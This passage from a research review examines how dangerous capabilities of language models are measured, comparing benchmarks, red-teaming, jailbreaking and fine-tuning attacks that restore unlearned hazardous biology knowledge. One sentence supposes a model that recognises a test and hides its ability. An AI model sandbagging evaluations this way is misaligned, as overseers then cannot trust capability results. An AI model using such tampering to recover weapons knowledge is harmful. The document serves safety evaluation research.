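| Old B | 25 | 25 |
| Old C | 30 | 20 |
| New A | 70 | 80 |
| New B | 75 | 75 |
| New C | 80 | 70 |

Among the old models, those that are better at biology are worse at hacking, with a correlation of −1. The same is true of the new models. Yet the correlation across all six is 0.95, and the first principal component explains 97% of the variance. The apparent single ability is mostly the difference between old and new models. Using ranks instead of raw scores lowers the correlation to 0.54, but with four such generations in the table, even the rank correlation would be 0.89.

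Epoch AI warns that the span of model release dates affects its own correlations. Some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models so far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any test. Correlations can be lower for a benchmark that covers only recent models.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measured the inflation. It collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, although only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks in its main analysis. The first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then removed the upward trend in each benchmark's scores by release date and repeated the analysis. The average correlation was still 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the variance, which is what the formula above gives for five benchmarks at that correlation.

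Kearns made a similar correction for model size, using scores on 19 kinds of reasoning task. Removing the part of each score that size could explain lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. So date and size each account for some of the general factor, but much of it remains after correcting for either. Neither study corrected for both, and differences in the quantity or quality of training data could explain some of what is left.

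### How many factors are there?

A large general factor can coexist with several smaller ones, as it does in many accounts of human intelligence. It is hard to tell which of the smaller ones are real.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, which they gave names such as "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgment". Two models with almost identical ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had clearly different profiles across the eight factors. Such differences matter to anyone choosing a model for a particular job, and might matter to an attacker too. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the one correct number, and the rules they used to reach it are lenient. They used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that explains more variance than a single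 test would, and they also aimed to explain 85% of the variance. In one of Krakauer's analyses, Kaiser's rule would have kept a second factor that parallel analysis rejected.

Kearns shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of statistical model. A conventional factor analysis of the reasoning tasks produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns then added each AI model's size to the analysis and used an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line to relate ability to scores. This produced three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns argues that the original dominant factor mainly reflected model size, and suspects the same of the "Comprehension" factor that Burnell and colleagues reported in 2023.

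Kearns's results cast doubt on that explanation. A version of the analysis with the S-shaped curve but without model size also gave three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve seems to have split the dominant factor whether or not the analysis included size. The three factors are still related to model size, and the method allows them to correlate with each other, so a general ability could still lie behind all three.

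Krakauer claims that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. The first component explained 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. But each group had only seven models. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.98, so a drop of this size could easily be due to chance. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%, and correlations tend to fall when many scores approach the top of the scale. In a four-benchmark analysis of even newer models, the first component explained 64% of the variance, but that group had just four models, too few for parallel analysis.

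Krakauer also looked at the correlations that remain after subtracting the first component from all 19 models' scores. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, and Krakauer takes this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But with five tests of roughly equal weight, the subtraction itself forces the average close to −1/4, even if there are no trade-offs. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. Hard mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59 after the subtraction, and school arithmetic and short programming tasks at 0.53. This suggests two smaller clusters of ability, but no second factor passed parallel analysis in any of Krakauer's tests.

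The evidence for a general factor is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular set of smaller factors. The number of abilities attributed to language models, whether three or eight, depends partly on the rule used to count them.

### Does hazardous knowledge follow general ability?

Studies so far mostly cover ordinary skills. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether various safety benchmarks, including one of hazardous knowledge, simply track general ability. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

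In a principal component analysis of 26 chat models' results on 12 general benchmarks, the first component explained 71% of the variance. Each model's score on this component served as its capabilities score. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The rank correlation between capabilities scores and WMDP results was −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity.

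WMDP's correlations with general ability are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model. More right answers on WMDP therefore gave a lower score. With the sign reversed, accuracy on the biology questions correlated with general ability at 0.875. GPQA, an ordinary test of advanced science that, like WMDP, wasn't among the 12 general benchmarks, correlated at 0.777. The test of dangerous biology thus followed general ability at least as closely as GPQA did.

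These models ranged from half a billion parameters to hundreds of times that size. Across such a range, almost any test of knowledge will track general ability, for the same reason that old and new models line up in the table above. Models close to a dangerous threshold are much more alike, and today's are far stronger than any in the study. The result therefore supports using general scores to screen out models that are obviously too weak to be dangerous, but it helps much less in judging which of two of the strongest models is more dangerous.

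Ren and colleagues also measured how well models resisted three kinds of jailbreak. Resistance had correlations of between −0.28 and −0.43 with general ability, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. A safeguard test therefore gives information that a general capability score doesn't, which is a good reason not to combine the two in a single number.

Epoch AI now publishes a separate Cyber index, which allows a more direct comparison between hacking ability and general ability. It includes many hacking tests that are not in Epoch AI's general index, and both indexes use the same scale. A model with a general score of 155 and a cyber score of 160 does as well on hacking tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field. A developer that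 used the general score to screen for danger could miss such a model.

### What a strong correlation leaves open

Even a perfect correlation across models wouldn't show that one mechanism produces all the scores. Epoch AI describes two situations that would look much the same in benchmark data. In the "deep" case, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but the scores still rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers work on them all.

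Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, because it would be less necessary if improvement in one area readily spread to others. That isn't conclusive either, as the specialised training could still improve other abilities. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. Krakauer explains that some think a general mental capacity causes test scores to correlate, while others think different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small processes.

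If the deep account is right, any big advance in science and programming will bring hazardous skills with it, and leaving virology out of the training data won't help much. If the contingent account is right, a company could train a model intensively on hacking without making it any better at biology. A developer is relying on the deep account if it clears a new model because the model's general scores are no higher than its predecessor's.

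Experiments on a single model could help decide between the two accounts. Ren and colleagues note that researchers can use WMDP to test techniques that suppress hazardous knowledge. If a technique lowers a model's WMDP score but leaves its general scores unchanged, hazardous knowledge and general ability are separable in that model, even if they correlate closely elsewhere.

Two hazards can become serious at different times even if their test scores are correlated. Suppose that a single ability, measured on Epoch AI's scale, completely determines scores on a hacking test and a biology test. The hacking test has a difficulty of 145 and the biology test 165, both have a slope of 0.1, and the developer sets the threshold for each at a score of 50%. A model with an ability of 150 is expected to score 62% on the hacking test and 18% on the biology test. Both tests would rank every model in the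 same order, but models would reach the hacking threshold 20 points earlier on the ability scale than the biology threshold.

When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon. This measure, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. On that estimate, the twenty points between the two thresholds would be a large gap, equal to four doublings. Reporting one level per hazard would therefore make sense even if a single ability lay behind all of them.

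### When scores stop separating models

A benchmark can rank models only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for them. It is *saturated* when several models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

That study tested whether models with the same perfect score still differ in ability. It grouped models by the half-year of their release and, for each period, selected the questions that the three strongest models from the previous period had all solved. Another AI model then compared newer models' correct answers to these easy questions, including any reasoning and tool use, in pairs with those of older models. The study used only these comparisons to predict how well the newer models would do on harder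 questions in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

Across 16 models, the researchers' predictions had an average squared error about a fifth as large as they would have got by assuming that every new model was as good as the average older one. That baseline is easy to beat, but scores alone could not beat it, because the researchers used only correct answers. Two models with full marks on the easy part of a cyber benchmark can therefore have very different chances on the hard part, and the way they solve the easy problems gives some indication of which is stronger. The method is not reliable enough to replace harder tests, and it can miss the kind of change a developer would most want to be warned about. When the researchers applied it to earlier periods, AI judges from late 2024 underestimated the first models trained to reason at length, which appeared in early 2025.

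Scores can also change with the answer format. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same 200 text puzzles twice, once with eight options and once with a blank to fill in. Without the options, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 38.5% and Grok 4 Fast fell from 69% to 55.5%. GPT-5 rose from 54% to 60.5%, a change small enough to be chance, but it moved from last of the three to first. A developer looking for the strongest of these models would have picked Grok 4 Fast with the options and GPT-5 without them.

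Saturation is a particular problem for hazard tests because the strongest models, whose level of ability is usually most in doubt, are the first to reach the top of the scale. If a new model scores 97% on a set of virology questions and its predecessor scored 96%, the developer can't tell from these scores whether the new model is only slightly better or can now guide a novice through work the questions didn't cover.

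## Does red-teaming measure the same thing as a benchmark?

A developer whose new model scores 97% on a virology quiz can ask virologists to question it directly. Questioning a helpful-only version tests the model's ability, while questioning the public product also tests its safeguards. Both exercises are called red-teaming, and researchers often treat both as tests of capability. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a paper on testing AI safety for real users, lists jailbreaking as a capability evaluation technique, though it adds that these tests also measure how robust a model's guardrails are.

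### Testing ability and testing safeguards

An attack on a product succeeds only if the model has the relevant ability and the safeguards fail. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study of models with published weights, estimates a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying the share of dangerous questions it answers by its accuracy on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. A model that answers 90% of dangerous questions and gets 20% of the stand-ins right scores 0.18, and so does a model that answers 20% and gets 90% right. The second model would be far more dangerous if someone stole its weights and trained away the refusals. A low attack success rate against a product is ambiguous in the same way, because the model may lack the ability or the safeguards may be blocking the attacks.

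Benchmarks can test safeguards as red-teaming does, although their questions are fixed and don't adapt to a model's answers. Scale AI's *Fortress* uses 500 adversarial prompts written by experienced red-teamers, and a panel of AI judges uses a list of yes-or-no questions to check each answer for usable harmful information. Each prompt also has a harmless version, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In its ranking of models from 2024 and 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13 out of 100 but refused 21% of the harmless requests. A June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a risk score of 62 and refused under 2%. Most of that gap reflects how readily the two models comply, so it is poor evidence about which of them knows more biology.

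There are therefore four kinds of test:

| | Refusals removed, or rarely triggered | Refusals and filters in place |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Knowledge quizzes such as WMDP | Sets of adversarial prompts such as Fortress |
| Testers who adapt | Experts probing a helpful-only model | Experts or software attacking the product |

A knowledge quiz and an attack on a product differ in both format and safeguards, so either could explain a disagreement between their results. Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *StabilityBench* that format matters even without adversarial experts. They added earlier conversation or misleading user remarks to four single-question benchmarks, two of them in mathematics, without changing the task. The performance of nine models fell considerably on three of the four benchmarks. At least one of those three must have been a mathematics benchmark, where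 refusals play no part.

The best way to find out whether a quiz and red-teaming measure the same ability is to compare quiz scores with experts' ratings of the same helpful-only models. This requires access to models without their usual protections, which creates its own risks, as Lu (2026) warns in *Safe AI Evaluation*. Testers who can't get a helpful-only model sometimes try to bypass the product's safeguards and then measure the model's ability. This approximation seems to be improving. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), jailbreaking reduced benchmark accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.1 for the stronger Opus 4.6.

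### The FUSE study

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a quiz with automated red-teaming on the same 12 commercial models. It ran three tests on each model, all on chemical and biological hazards. Four were Claude models, four were GPT models, three were from DeepSeek and one was from Kimi. They were released between March 2023 and August 2026.

- **Knowledge.** The models answered 3,773 four-option questions in biology and chemistry. Item response theory converts the answers into an ability score in units called logits. On a question of medium difficulty, one extra logit raises the chance of a right answer by about 17 percentage points.
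- **Defense.** In each of 298 scenarios, a software red-teamer pressed the model for harmful help over five rounds and adapted to its replies. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the whole conversation from 0 to 100, with a higher score for a model that gave less away. Empty replies counted as refusals.
- **Harm.** The models received 200 open-ended questions. Software set aside refusals and empty replies, and the judge scored the remaining answers from 0 to 100 for how complete, practical and original they were and how easily someone could get the resources they called for. The average is the model's "conditional severity", because it covers only the questions that the model answered.

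Defense scores ran from 60.2 for DeepSeek-V3 to 99.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8. Severity varied much less, from 69.3 to 78.0. Jin and colleagues then calculated how similarly each pair of measures ranked the 12 models:

| Pair of measures | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and defense | 0.557 | 0.022 to 0.875 |
| Knowledge and severity | 0.469 | −0.217 to 0.852 |
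| Defense and severity | 0.326 | −0.283 to 0.782 |

They conclude that the three measures are "non-redundant". In their clearest example, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have knowledge scores only 0.01 logits apart but defense scores 29.7 points apart. They also found that when models with strong defenses did comply, the content they wrote was no less usable. Opus 4.8 tied for the highest defense score and had the highest severity.

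Jin and colleagues define dangerous capability as a model's ability to help an attacker who has access only through the developer's public interface progress from acquiring knowledge to getting past refusals to obtaining usable instructions. They argue that measuring knowledge alone overstates the danger, since a model may contain hazardous knowledge but refuse to share it, and that a high refusal rate can understate the danger, since a model that refuses most requests may still give detailed help with the rest. Severity can't be interpreted without knowing how often the model complies. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every harm question, with a severity of 69.6, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of answers but had a severity of 77.1. Multiplying severity by the share of questions answered gives almost the same figure for both, 69.6 and 69.0, so the product hides the difference between them.

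This wider definition suits a company choosing which model to buy, because its staff will use the product with the filters on. It works badly as a basis for capability levels. Under OpenAI's rules, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI first establishes how capable a model is, then requires matching safeguards and measures their effectiveness separately. If refusals lowered a model's capability level, a well-guarded model could fall below the threshold that requires those safeguards. The definition also doesn't fit the theft of a model's weights, since a thief can run the model without the developer's filters.

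### What the FUSE correlations show

Twelve models are too few to establish how closely the measures are related. The intervals range from a negative or near-zero relationship to a very strong one, and none of the three correlations remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Jin and colleagues accept this and describe the measures as non-redundant rather than independent.

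A bigger problem for deciding whether capability is one property is that only one of the three correlations compares two measures of ability. Knowledge is an ability, and severity largely is too, since it depends on how good a model's answers are once it gives them. Defense measures safeguards. A model can know a lot and still refuse to answer, but that isn't evidence that capability is several properties. The relevant correlation is therefore the 0.469 between knowledge and severity, and its interval includes both zero and 0.85.

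Even that comparison provides little evidence about weapons. Of the 200 harm questions, 84 come from a test of laboratory safety and 66 from a test of ordinary laboratory protocols, which helps explain why models answered between 77% and 100% of them. The knowledge questions have a similar weakness, because 3,469 of the 3,773 cover prerequisite science, the general background someone would need before learning anything specifically hazardous. When Jin and colleagues ranked the models on the other 304 questions alone, the result correlated at 0.93 with the ranking on all the questions, so the background questions seem to have distorted the order very little. This check is stronger for chemistry than for biology, which supplied only 39 of the 304.

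The pair of models with matching knowledge is less striking on closer inspection:

| Model | Biology knowledge | Chemistry knowledge | Average knowledge | Defense | Defense, conversations without empty replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.29 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 89.9 | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.20 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 73.3 | 73.4 |

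Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 match only on average. DeepSeek-V3 is better at biology and Claude Opus 4 at chemistry, each by about half a logit, which is several times the standard error. Much of the gap in defense also comes from empty replies. Claude Opus 4 returned nothing in 68% of turns, and Jin and colleagues suspect that a filter on the company's servers, rather than the model itself, was responsible. In the 76 conversations without empty replies, Claude Opus 4's lead over DeepSeek-V3 shrinks from 29.7 points to 9.2. Those conversations may not be typical, since a filter would probably block the most alarming requests, but they suggest that the filter accounts for much of the lead.

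GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are a better example. They answered 78.6% and 79.3% of the hazard-specific questions correctly, yet GPT-5.4 leads by 21 points in defense, and the lead is the same in conversations without empty replies. So models with similar hazardous knowledge can differ greatly in how well they resist attack. A small cybersecurity trial in the same study is weaker evidence because its quiz was too easy to reveal any difference in knowledge. Three models scored from 31.6 to 61.2 in defense, but all scored at least 98.7% on the quiz.

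Each stage also has only one main method. Knowledge always means a multiple-choice score, while defense always means an AI judge's opinion of a long conversation, so nothing in the three correlations can separate the stage from the way the researchers measured it. FUSE comes close to Campbell and Fiske's matrix if biology and chemistry are the traits and the quiz and red-teaming are the methods. The published scores for each model are enough to calculate these rank correlations:

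| Pair of scores | What they share | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge and chemistry knowledge | Test | 0.70 |
| Biology defense and chemistry defense | Test | 0.89 |
| Biology knowledge and biology defense | Subject | 0.27 |
| Chemistry knowledge and chemistry defense | Subject | 0.66 |
| Biology knowledge and chemistry defense | Neither | 0.55 |
| Chemistry knowledge and biology defense | Neither | 0.55 |

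A model's resistance to attack in biology predicts its resistance in chemistry much better than it predicts its knowledge of biology. Scores that share a subject correlate at 0.46 on average, no higher than scores that share neither subject nor test. This looks like what Campbell and Fiske would expect if scores mostly reflected the method. But even perfect methods would produce the same table if knowledge and safeguards are different things, and that explanation is equally possible. The intervals are also wide. With 12 models, the interval around a correlation of 0.27 runs from about −0.36 to 0.73, and the interval around 0.70 runs from 0.21 to 0.91.

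One part of the study measures refusal in two ways, through the defense score and the share of harm questions that a model doesn't answer. The two measures correlate at 0.87, but this is weaker evidence of convergence than it would be if they were separate, because both count empty replies as refusals. The share of empty replies alone correlates at 0.935 with the defense score, so a few companies' filters may account for much of the agreement.

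The 41 months between the oldest and newest models may also have inflated the correlation between knowledge and defense, just as a wide span of release dates inflates correlations between benchmark scores. Among the six models released in 2026, the rank correlation is only 0.09. Six models are too few to settle the matter, but a larger study also found a weak link. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, compared general capability with resistance to jailbreaks in 41 models and found a correlation of 0.34, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.60. Within individual companies, the correlation between capability and safety was positive in some cases and negative in others. Among the older models that Ren and colleagues studied, more capable models tended to be slightly less resistant.

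These mixed results make sense if resistance depends mainly on how much effort a developer puts into safeguards. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public red-teaming competition in which attacks succeeded at substantially different rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of similar ability. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safeguards vary in strength both between companies and between weapons-related and cyber requests. In FUSE, Claude Opus 4's defenses score 15 points higher in biology than in chemistry, although its knowledge of chemistry is stronger.

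### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Red-teamers who attack a product often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals they achieved. A developer might want to rank models by these rates, as it does by benchmark scores. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rankings are often meaningless. According to the paper, two rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each estimate is accurate.

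The first condition often fails because researchers count successes differently. One study compared two ways of attacking an older Llama model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request, picked the most promising and counted a success if it was harmful. For the second, they judged a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 would be 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The first method could therefore have scored much higher without being any better per attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% in most of the settings the original study had compared. The chance of at least one success in 49 responses was much higher in some settings than in others.

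As with pass@k, the right number of attempts depends on the attacker, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show which method is stronger or which model is safer.

The second condition fails when the requests aren't harmful or the judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from another study, which had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers such requests may be behaving as intended.

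Judges can create differences between models that are equally safe. Let α be the true share of harmful responses, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly flags, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The expected success rate is then:

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose two models both give harmful responses half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, the judge flags 90% of the harmful responses and 30% of the harmless ones, so the reported rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60%. For the second, it flags 76% and 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The reported rates differ by 14 points even though the true rates are the same. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is the same for both models.

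FUSE shows how large these errors can be. Three human experts scored samples of 50 conversations and 50 harm answers. The AI judge ranked them in roughly the same order, with correlations of 0.78 for defense and 0.63 for harm, but scored them 23.8 and 18.4 points higher on average. Its scores were especially inflated for defenses that the experts considered unsafe, so weak models looked stronger than they were. The judge, an OpenAI model, also scored GPT models' harm answers 7.9 points higher than other AI judges did, while the gap for other model families was 1.4 to 2.6 points. Severity scores span only 8.6 points, so a bias of this size could easily change the order of the models. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank models, and warn against relying on small differences in severity.

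Red-teaming can still show that a harmful output is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exercises that serve as an "existence proof", where one genuine example is enough. But that example may not be much use to an attacker. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that red-teaming exercises usually stop once harmful content appears, without checking whether anyone could act on it or could have found the same material with a search engine.

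### What a clean result proves

Sometimes testers try hundreds of harmful requests and the model refuses them all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should reassure them.

Suppose that a model is either risky, producing harmful output in response to a share p of the prompts, or safer, doing so for a smaller share rp. If r is 0.5, the safer model fails half as often. The chance that the risky model gets through n independent prompts without a single harmful output is (1 − p)^n, and for the safer model it is (1 − rp)^n. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

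Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

By Bayes' rule, testers who see a clean result should multiply their odds that the model is the risky one by Λ. A value near 0 is strong reassurance, while a value of 1 means that they have learned nothing. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so ln Λ is approximately −np + nrp, or −np(1 − r). If the testers want Λ to be no higher than some target τ, they need about this many prompts:

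n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

To halve the odds that the model is the risky one, the testers set τ to 0.5. With p at 1% and r at 0.5, the formula gives 0.693/0.005, or about 139 clean prompts, and the exact calculation gives 138. Testers who started at a 50% chance that the model is the risky one would then put it at a third. But if p is 0.1%, even 520 clean prompts, the size of the widely used test set AdvBench, give a likelihood ratio of only 0.77, which would lower that 50% to about 44%.

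The number of prompts needed grows in proportion as the harm becomes rarer. Kaur gives these figures for r = 0.5:

| Target | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last row is for testers who start with even odds that the model is safe and consider releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty to rule out a common kind of harm but far too few to rule out a rare one. Nobody has good estimates of how often models give catastrophic help with weapons. Kaur claims only that, on current evidence, such help may be too rare for benchmarks to rule out.

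These numbers depend on the alternatives being compared. Telling a 0.1% harm rate from a 0.05% rate is hard, and testers may care more about telling it from zero. Setting r to 0 halves the number of prompts needed, and 520 clean prompts then give a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77, which is still weak evidence against a 0.1% rate.

Real test sets are also less informative than their size suggests, because many prompts are variations on one another. If prompts come in groups of 25 and responses within a group correlate at 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of prompts by 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. A clean result also applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular test sets resemble each other about three times as closely as they resemble real users' requests, though the requests came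 from ordinary users rather than attackers.

The calculation helps explain apparent disagreements between benchmarks and red-teaming. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% will pass a 520-prompt test without a failure 59% of the time. If red-teamers then get a harmful answer from it, the two results are compatible, and the tests need not have measured different properties. A clean result is also almost no evidence that a model is incapable of a harmful output, because a capable model that rarely produces it would usually pass too.

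Red-teamers can do better than a fixed list of prompts if they are good at telling risky models from safe ones. Kaur extends the formula by replacing p and rp with q₁ and q₀, the chances that a whole red-teaming campaign succeeds against a risky model and against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is as reassuring as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if a second team has the same 90% success rate against risky models and would also succeed against an acceptable model 85% of the time, a failure gives a ratio of only 0.67, and five failed campaigns by that team are less reassuring than one by the first. A campaign counts as a single trial however many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

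To use this formula, testers have to estimate both chances. For q₁, they need a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous ability, so that they can measure how often their red-teamers bring it out. Laboratories often build such models, but Kaur says that almost none publish the success rate. The estimate would be too high if the new model could recognise a test and hide its ability while the control did not. The chance of success against an acceptable model, q₀, is harder to estimate, because testers first need a model they have good reason to consider acceptable.

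## What does fine-tuning show that prompting does not?

If red-teamers fail to elicit an ability, that doesn't prove the model lacks it, because nobody can try every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read) than particles in the known universe. Testers who can change the model itself can also fine-tune it, and a little of this further training sometimes brings out an ability that a long search for prompts has missed.

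### Why prompting gives only a lower bound

Testers usually report the best score among the prompts they tried. An untried prompt might do better, and changing the model might do better still:

best score with the prompts tried ≤ best score with any prompt ≤ best score with any prompt and any allowed change to the model

The last step holds because leaving the model alone counts as one of the allowed changes. The inequalities apply to true success rates, so a lucky run or leaked questions can still make a measured score too high. Testers also don't always find the best changes, and a bad training run can make a model worse.

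Researchers call such changes tampering. The most common kind is fine-tuning on harmful or specialised examples, or on ordinary text, which can weaken refusals by accident. Pruning deletes some of the model's weights. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. Anyone can do all of this to an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. For other models, Che and colleagues recommend tampering as a stress test, much as engineers design buildings to withstand several times the expected load.

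### Eleven methods on 65 variants of one model

Che and colleagues used eight methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to lose hazardous biology knowledge, a process called unlearning. They saved eight versions from each training run and added one model that another team had published, which gave 65 variants. On every variant, they tried five methods that change the input and six that alter the model, and measured how much each raised accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP.

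The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. The most successful variant produced by ELM, one of the unlearning methods, answered 24% correctly, about what guessing among four options would give. The best input-based method raised this score to 38%, and the best model-altering method to 71%. Testers who used only prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone, even though a short training run could restore the full score.

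ELM's result wasn't unusual. For seven of the eight unlearning methods, the most successful variant reached at least 57% after tampering. The exception was TAR, which was designed to resist tampering. It reached only 36% but left the model barely fluent. The fine-tuning took no more than 16 training steps.

Che and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning could serve as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve. They used two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning, which trained the variants on biology papers to bring the knowledge back. The better of the two did at least as well as the best input-based method on 64 of the 65 variants. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompting method kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 variants. Altering a model doesn't guarantee an upper bound, though. On the original model, the best input-based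 method reached 75% and the best model-altering method only 71%.

To see how far the eleven methods overlap, the researchers ran a principal component analysis on the gains, with a row for each variant and a column for each method. Three components explained 89% of the variation, compared with about 27% if the methods had been unrelated and equally variable. The first component separates the two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning from the other nine methods. Pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text also alter the weights, but they behaved more like some of the prompting methods.

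The eleven methods therefore give far fewer than eleven separate pieces of information, but more than one. A variant's resistance to prompts is a poor guide to its resistance to adversarial fine-tuning, so no single method can replace the rest. Che and colleagues used four methods to predict the worst result that prompting would produce, and the correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.77 with input-based methods alone to 0.83 with a mixture of both kinds.

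All 65 variants started with the same knowledge of biology, so they differ mainly in how robustly their training suppressed it. The three components therefore should not be read as three kinds of dangerous capability. The analysis also does not show whether the eleven methods would agree about models that know different amounts of biology.

The 89% figure is also less reliable than 65 variants would suggest, since eight snapshots of one training run are closely related. Che and colleagues centred each column but describe no rescaling to equal variance, so the methods whose gains varied most had the most influence. This may partly explain why fine-tuning appears separate from the other methods. They repeated the analysis with jailbreaks on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and three components explained 96% of the variation, but nine models can produce at most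 eight components. Both experiments used descendants of one small model, and the main one used a single multiple-choice test. Larger models, or tests of practical work, might give a different number of components.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or create it?

A model that does well on biology questions after training on biology papers might have learned the answers from the papers rather than known them beforehand. Che and colleagues found that a single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. Learning from the papers is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of their variants, since it is hard to see how so little text could teach the answers to such a broad test.

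Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already designed an experiment to distinguish the two explanations. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Retraining can't have taught the model the facts in the test, so if the model answers correctly, the information must have survived in the weights.

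The test defines a fact as removed when the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero, meaning that the weights contain no information about the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead, the weights after successful unlearning should be the same, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can calculate mutual information for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as an approximation.

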